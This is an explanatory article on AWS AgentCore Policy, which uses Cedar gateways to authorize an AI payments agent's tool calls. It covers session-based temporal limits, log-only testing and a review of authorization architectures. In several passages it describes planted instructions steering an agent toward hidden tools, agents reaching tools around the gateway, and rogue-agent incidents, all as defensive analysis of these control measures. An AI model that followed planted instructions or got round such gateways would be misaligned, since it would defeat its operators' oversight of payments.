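Suppose an employee asks the bank's payments agent to send $3,000 to Smith, and the agent runs on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service. Based on AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* and its account of how the product uses Cedar, the request takes this path:

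1. The bank's application sends the request to the gateway with an access token that identifies the employee and a session ID that the application has chosen. The gateway ties the session to the employee. If a colleague sends the same ID, the gateway keeps a separate history for the colleague.
2. The gateway creates a second token, signed by AWS and valid for 15 minutes, that contains the session ID and the employee's identity. It forwards the request and this token to the agent.
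3. The agent asks for a list of tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would deny whatever the arguments.
4. The model proposes the transfer. Runtime exchanges the token for a new one with the same session and employee, and sends the call to the gateway.
5. The policy engine evaluates the call. Cedar conditions read the role and the amount, temporal conditions read the session's history, and content checks return a confidence score.
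6. The gateway forwards the call to the transfer tool if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

The agent's code never handles the session ID, and AWS says no intermediary can alter the token. A planted instruction therefore shouldn't be able to move the agent into a new session and reset the hourly total in rule B.

AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been told about. But a planted instruction could name the hidden tool, so the bank still needs the check in step 5.

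Because the gateway denies by default, a tool that a developer adds next month stays blocked until a policy permits it.

AWS also analyses the whole set of policies when a customer attaches it, and rejects the set if it finds logical errors. In one example, a policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, which blocks every refund the first permits. Customers can apparently override such findings, since a sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* sets the validation mode to "ignore all findings".

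### How far a session reaches

The application's choice of session ID determines which earlier calls a temporal policy takes into account. It affects rules B and C differently:

| Session ID | Rule B (hourly total) | Rule C (prior approval) |
|---|---|---|
| New for each request | Limits only the single transfer | Denies every transfer |
| New for each conversation | Total restarts with each conversation | Approval counts only in that conversation |
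| One for each employee | Total covers all the employee's conversations | Approval carries over to later conversations |

AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation and warns that a new ID for each request effectively disables temporal policies. A new ID for each request would disable limits such as rule B, but rule C would instead block all transfers because the history would never contain an approval.

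Even with one ID for each employee, ten employees could have the agent transfer $50,000 within an hour. Authenticated gateways keep a separate history for each caller, so no choice of ID produces a total across employees. On a gateway without authentication, callers who use the same ID share one history, but AWS calls temporal policies there "advisory only" because the gateway can't distinguish between them. If rule B is meant to cover the whole bank, the payment service has to keep the total.

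In one of AWS's examples, a temporal rule is too weak for its stated requirement, which is that software tests must pass before an agent deploys a new version. As AWS describes it, the rule requires only that the agent has called the test tool earlier in the session, so it would allow a deployment after failed tests. The rule would also have to check the test tool's result.

AWS also limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, with at most three temporal operators in each, which may be too few for a long procedure. Temporal policies require the gateway and its targets to be in the same AWS account and region, so a bank that keeps its payment systems in a separate account would have to reorganize them or enforce rules B and C elsewhere.

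### Trying out a policy on live traffic

Before the bank enforces a new policy, it can run the policy in log-only mode. The engine then evaluates the policy on every real request and records the result without acting on it. A counter shows how many decisions the policy would have changed. According to AWS, a count that stays at zero means enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

The counter tests each log-only policy separately against the policies already in force. Suppose the bank drafts one log-only policy that permits supervisors to make transfers and another that prohibits them from making foreign transfers. No policy in force lets supervisors make transfers, so the prohibition changes no decision and its count stays at zero. Once both policies are in force, the prohibition will block supervisors' foreign transfers.

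When a rule depends on earlier actions, log-only mode can also show more denials than enforcement would produce. Suppose the bank receives requests to transfer $3,000, $3,000 and $1,000, in that order, within an hour. If the bank enforces rule B, the engine denies the second transfer but allows the third, because denied transfers don't count and the total is only $4,000. In log-only mode, the second transfer goes ahead and counts towards the total, which the third brings to $7,000. The log therefore shows that rule B would have denied both the second and third transfers.

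Like replay, log-only mode also doesn't test how the agent responds to a denial. It can still reveal a wrongly named role or an unexpected kind of legitimate call before customers notice.

The bank can also set the whole engine to log-only, which overrides the settings of individual policies. If somebody forgets to switch it back, every policy can be listed as active while the gateway blocks nothing.

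### Proofs, tests and classifiers in one product

The parts of AgentCore Policy rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Part | Basis for relying on it |
|---|---|
| Default deny, and the rule that a prohibition wins | Lean proofs about a model of Cedar, and random tests that compare the production code with the model |
| Analysis of policies without history | Lean proofs that assume a correct solver, and tests of the production version |
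| Temporal conditions | Tests, since Cedar's proofs and analysis don't cover them |
| Identity passed between services | A cryptographic signature and AWS's code for issuing tokens |
| Content checks | A statistical classifier and a threshold chosen by the customer |
| Policies drafted from English | A language model, followed by schema and solver checks |

The content checks rely on a classifier's estimates, but they are easy to mistake for exact rules because they appear in the same policy language. In AWS's example, a policy forbids a call if a classifier's confidence that the user's message contains violence is above 0.7. Cedar enforces this policy as strictly as any other, but a violent message that scores 0.69 gets through. AWS recommends collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic, comparing them with people's labels for the same messages, and using the results to choose a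 threshold. This gives an estimated error rate, which can change when customers or attackers change what they write.

Temporal rules can now be drafted from English too, as described in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Cedar's solver checks don't cover temporal rules, so a reader has more to check in a draft of rule C than in a draft of rule A.

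### What the operator has to supply

AWS runs the gateway and stores the event history, but the bank still has to authenticate callers, choose session IDs and stop agents from reaching the tools by another route. The bank also has to give the gateway permission to obtain the tokens that link calls to a session. AWS warns that temporal policies can't be enforced without this permission, and the bank should test whether the gateway then refuses calls or lets them through. If a request passes through software outside AgentCore, such as another company's gateway, the bank has to write code that forwards the token.

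A bank that ran Dogwood on its own servers would also have to build a trustworthy event log. InfoQ lists what this requires, and each item matters for the bank's rules:

- **Trusted timestamps.** If an attacker can set the clock forward by an hour, earlier transfers drop out of rule B's total.
- **Authenticated events.** A forged approval is enough to satisfy rule C.
- **Consistent names.** If the transfer tool starts to call the amount `value`, a rule that adds up `amount` misses the new transfers.
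- **Durable storage.** If a restart erases the log, the hourly total goes back to zero.
- **Separate histories.** Otherwise one customer's approval could authorize another customer's payment.

The bank would also need to log decisions and settle how long to keep the histories, which contain sensitive data.

A gateway checks the tool call but not what the tool does with it. In an example from AWS, an agent answering a question about a group of patients may have permission to use the database tool, but that doesn't determine which patients' records the tool should read on its behalf. AWS has published a separate project, TOLAP, for access control over individual objects.

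### Other gateways and the lack of operating figures

PolicyLayer sells a similar hosted gateway for tools connected through MCP and promotes it as an alternative for agents that run outside AWS. The company says its gateway denies calls by default, applies rules to arguments, limits call rates, can require approval and keeps an audit log.

Rex, an open-source AWS project, checks actions inside the machine. According to AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, scripts written for Rex can access the system only through operations it provides, such as reading a file or restarting a service, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. If an agent could run scripts only through Rex, the bank could forbid it to read the file that contains the payment service's key.

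In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), Delta Air Lines' chief architect described a gateway switch the company built, which blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch can limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, but unlike rule A, it doesn't decide whether a particular call is allowed. Delta's agents still work under human supervision.

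Published figures give little information about how well such gateways work in practice. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists "thousands of requests per second" among the features of AgentCore Policy. This claim is about capacity, not how often the gateway denies a call, how many denials are mistaken or how many tasks then fail.

AWS's customers could help answer these questions. AgentCore logs policy decisions, and AWS says a companion service uses models to score how often agents reach their goals. A company that published both the logs and the scores could give at least a rough estimate of the safe success rate on real tasks.

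### The review of authorization architectures

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources chosen from about 180 candidates. They argue that each important action an agent takes should be traceable to the person who authorized it, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from beginning to end.

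The paper turns these aims into seven structural requirements (R1 to R7), derived from established security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program no more authority than it needs. It applies the requirements to three configurations that organizations can deploy today. It also traces one denied call from the human instruction to the audit record and shows how the outcome changes depending on where the check happens.

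Their analysis separates two things that a gateway has to check together. One is who holds authority and who passed it on, from the user through the company and its main agent to any sub-agents and tools. The other is where the content behind a proposed call came from. An employee may have given the payments agent full authority to pay suppliers, but that doesn't authorize the agent to pay whichever account a supplier's email names.

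AgentCore's Cedar rules address authority. For the origin of content, the product offers rules about earlier calls and a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Unlike the information flow systems described earlier, neither tracks an account number from the email to the transfer.

The review names two main unresolved gaps. One is runtime enforcement, which means checking each call as it is made. The other is a limit on the combined effect of many calls (requirement R4), such as Rule B or a cap on the total that ten helper agents may spend.

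The review covers work up to mid-2026, so it predates AWS's temporal policies. These policies narrow the second gap by letting the gateway add up calls within a session, but totals still don't extend across callers. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has since announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. This would help attribute spending to the right agent, but someone would still need to total it across agents.

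### What an incident can show about a gateway

ITPro also reports repeated incidents with so-called rogue agents in 2026, including a series of breaches over the summer. An incident is evidence about authorization gateways only if investigators can establish whether the agent's action went through software that enforced rules, and whether any of those rules forbade it.

The repair depends on how the money left the bank. If it left through a call that never reached the gateway, the bank has to close that route, and a better policy won't help. If the gateway checked the call and no rule forbade it, the bank needs another rule. If a rule forbade the call but the engine was in log-only mode, the bank only has to switch on enforcement.

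The bank can often distinguish these cases by comparing its account statements with the gateway's decision log. A transfer that appears on a statement but is missing from the log probably did not go through the gateway.
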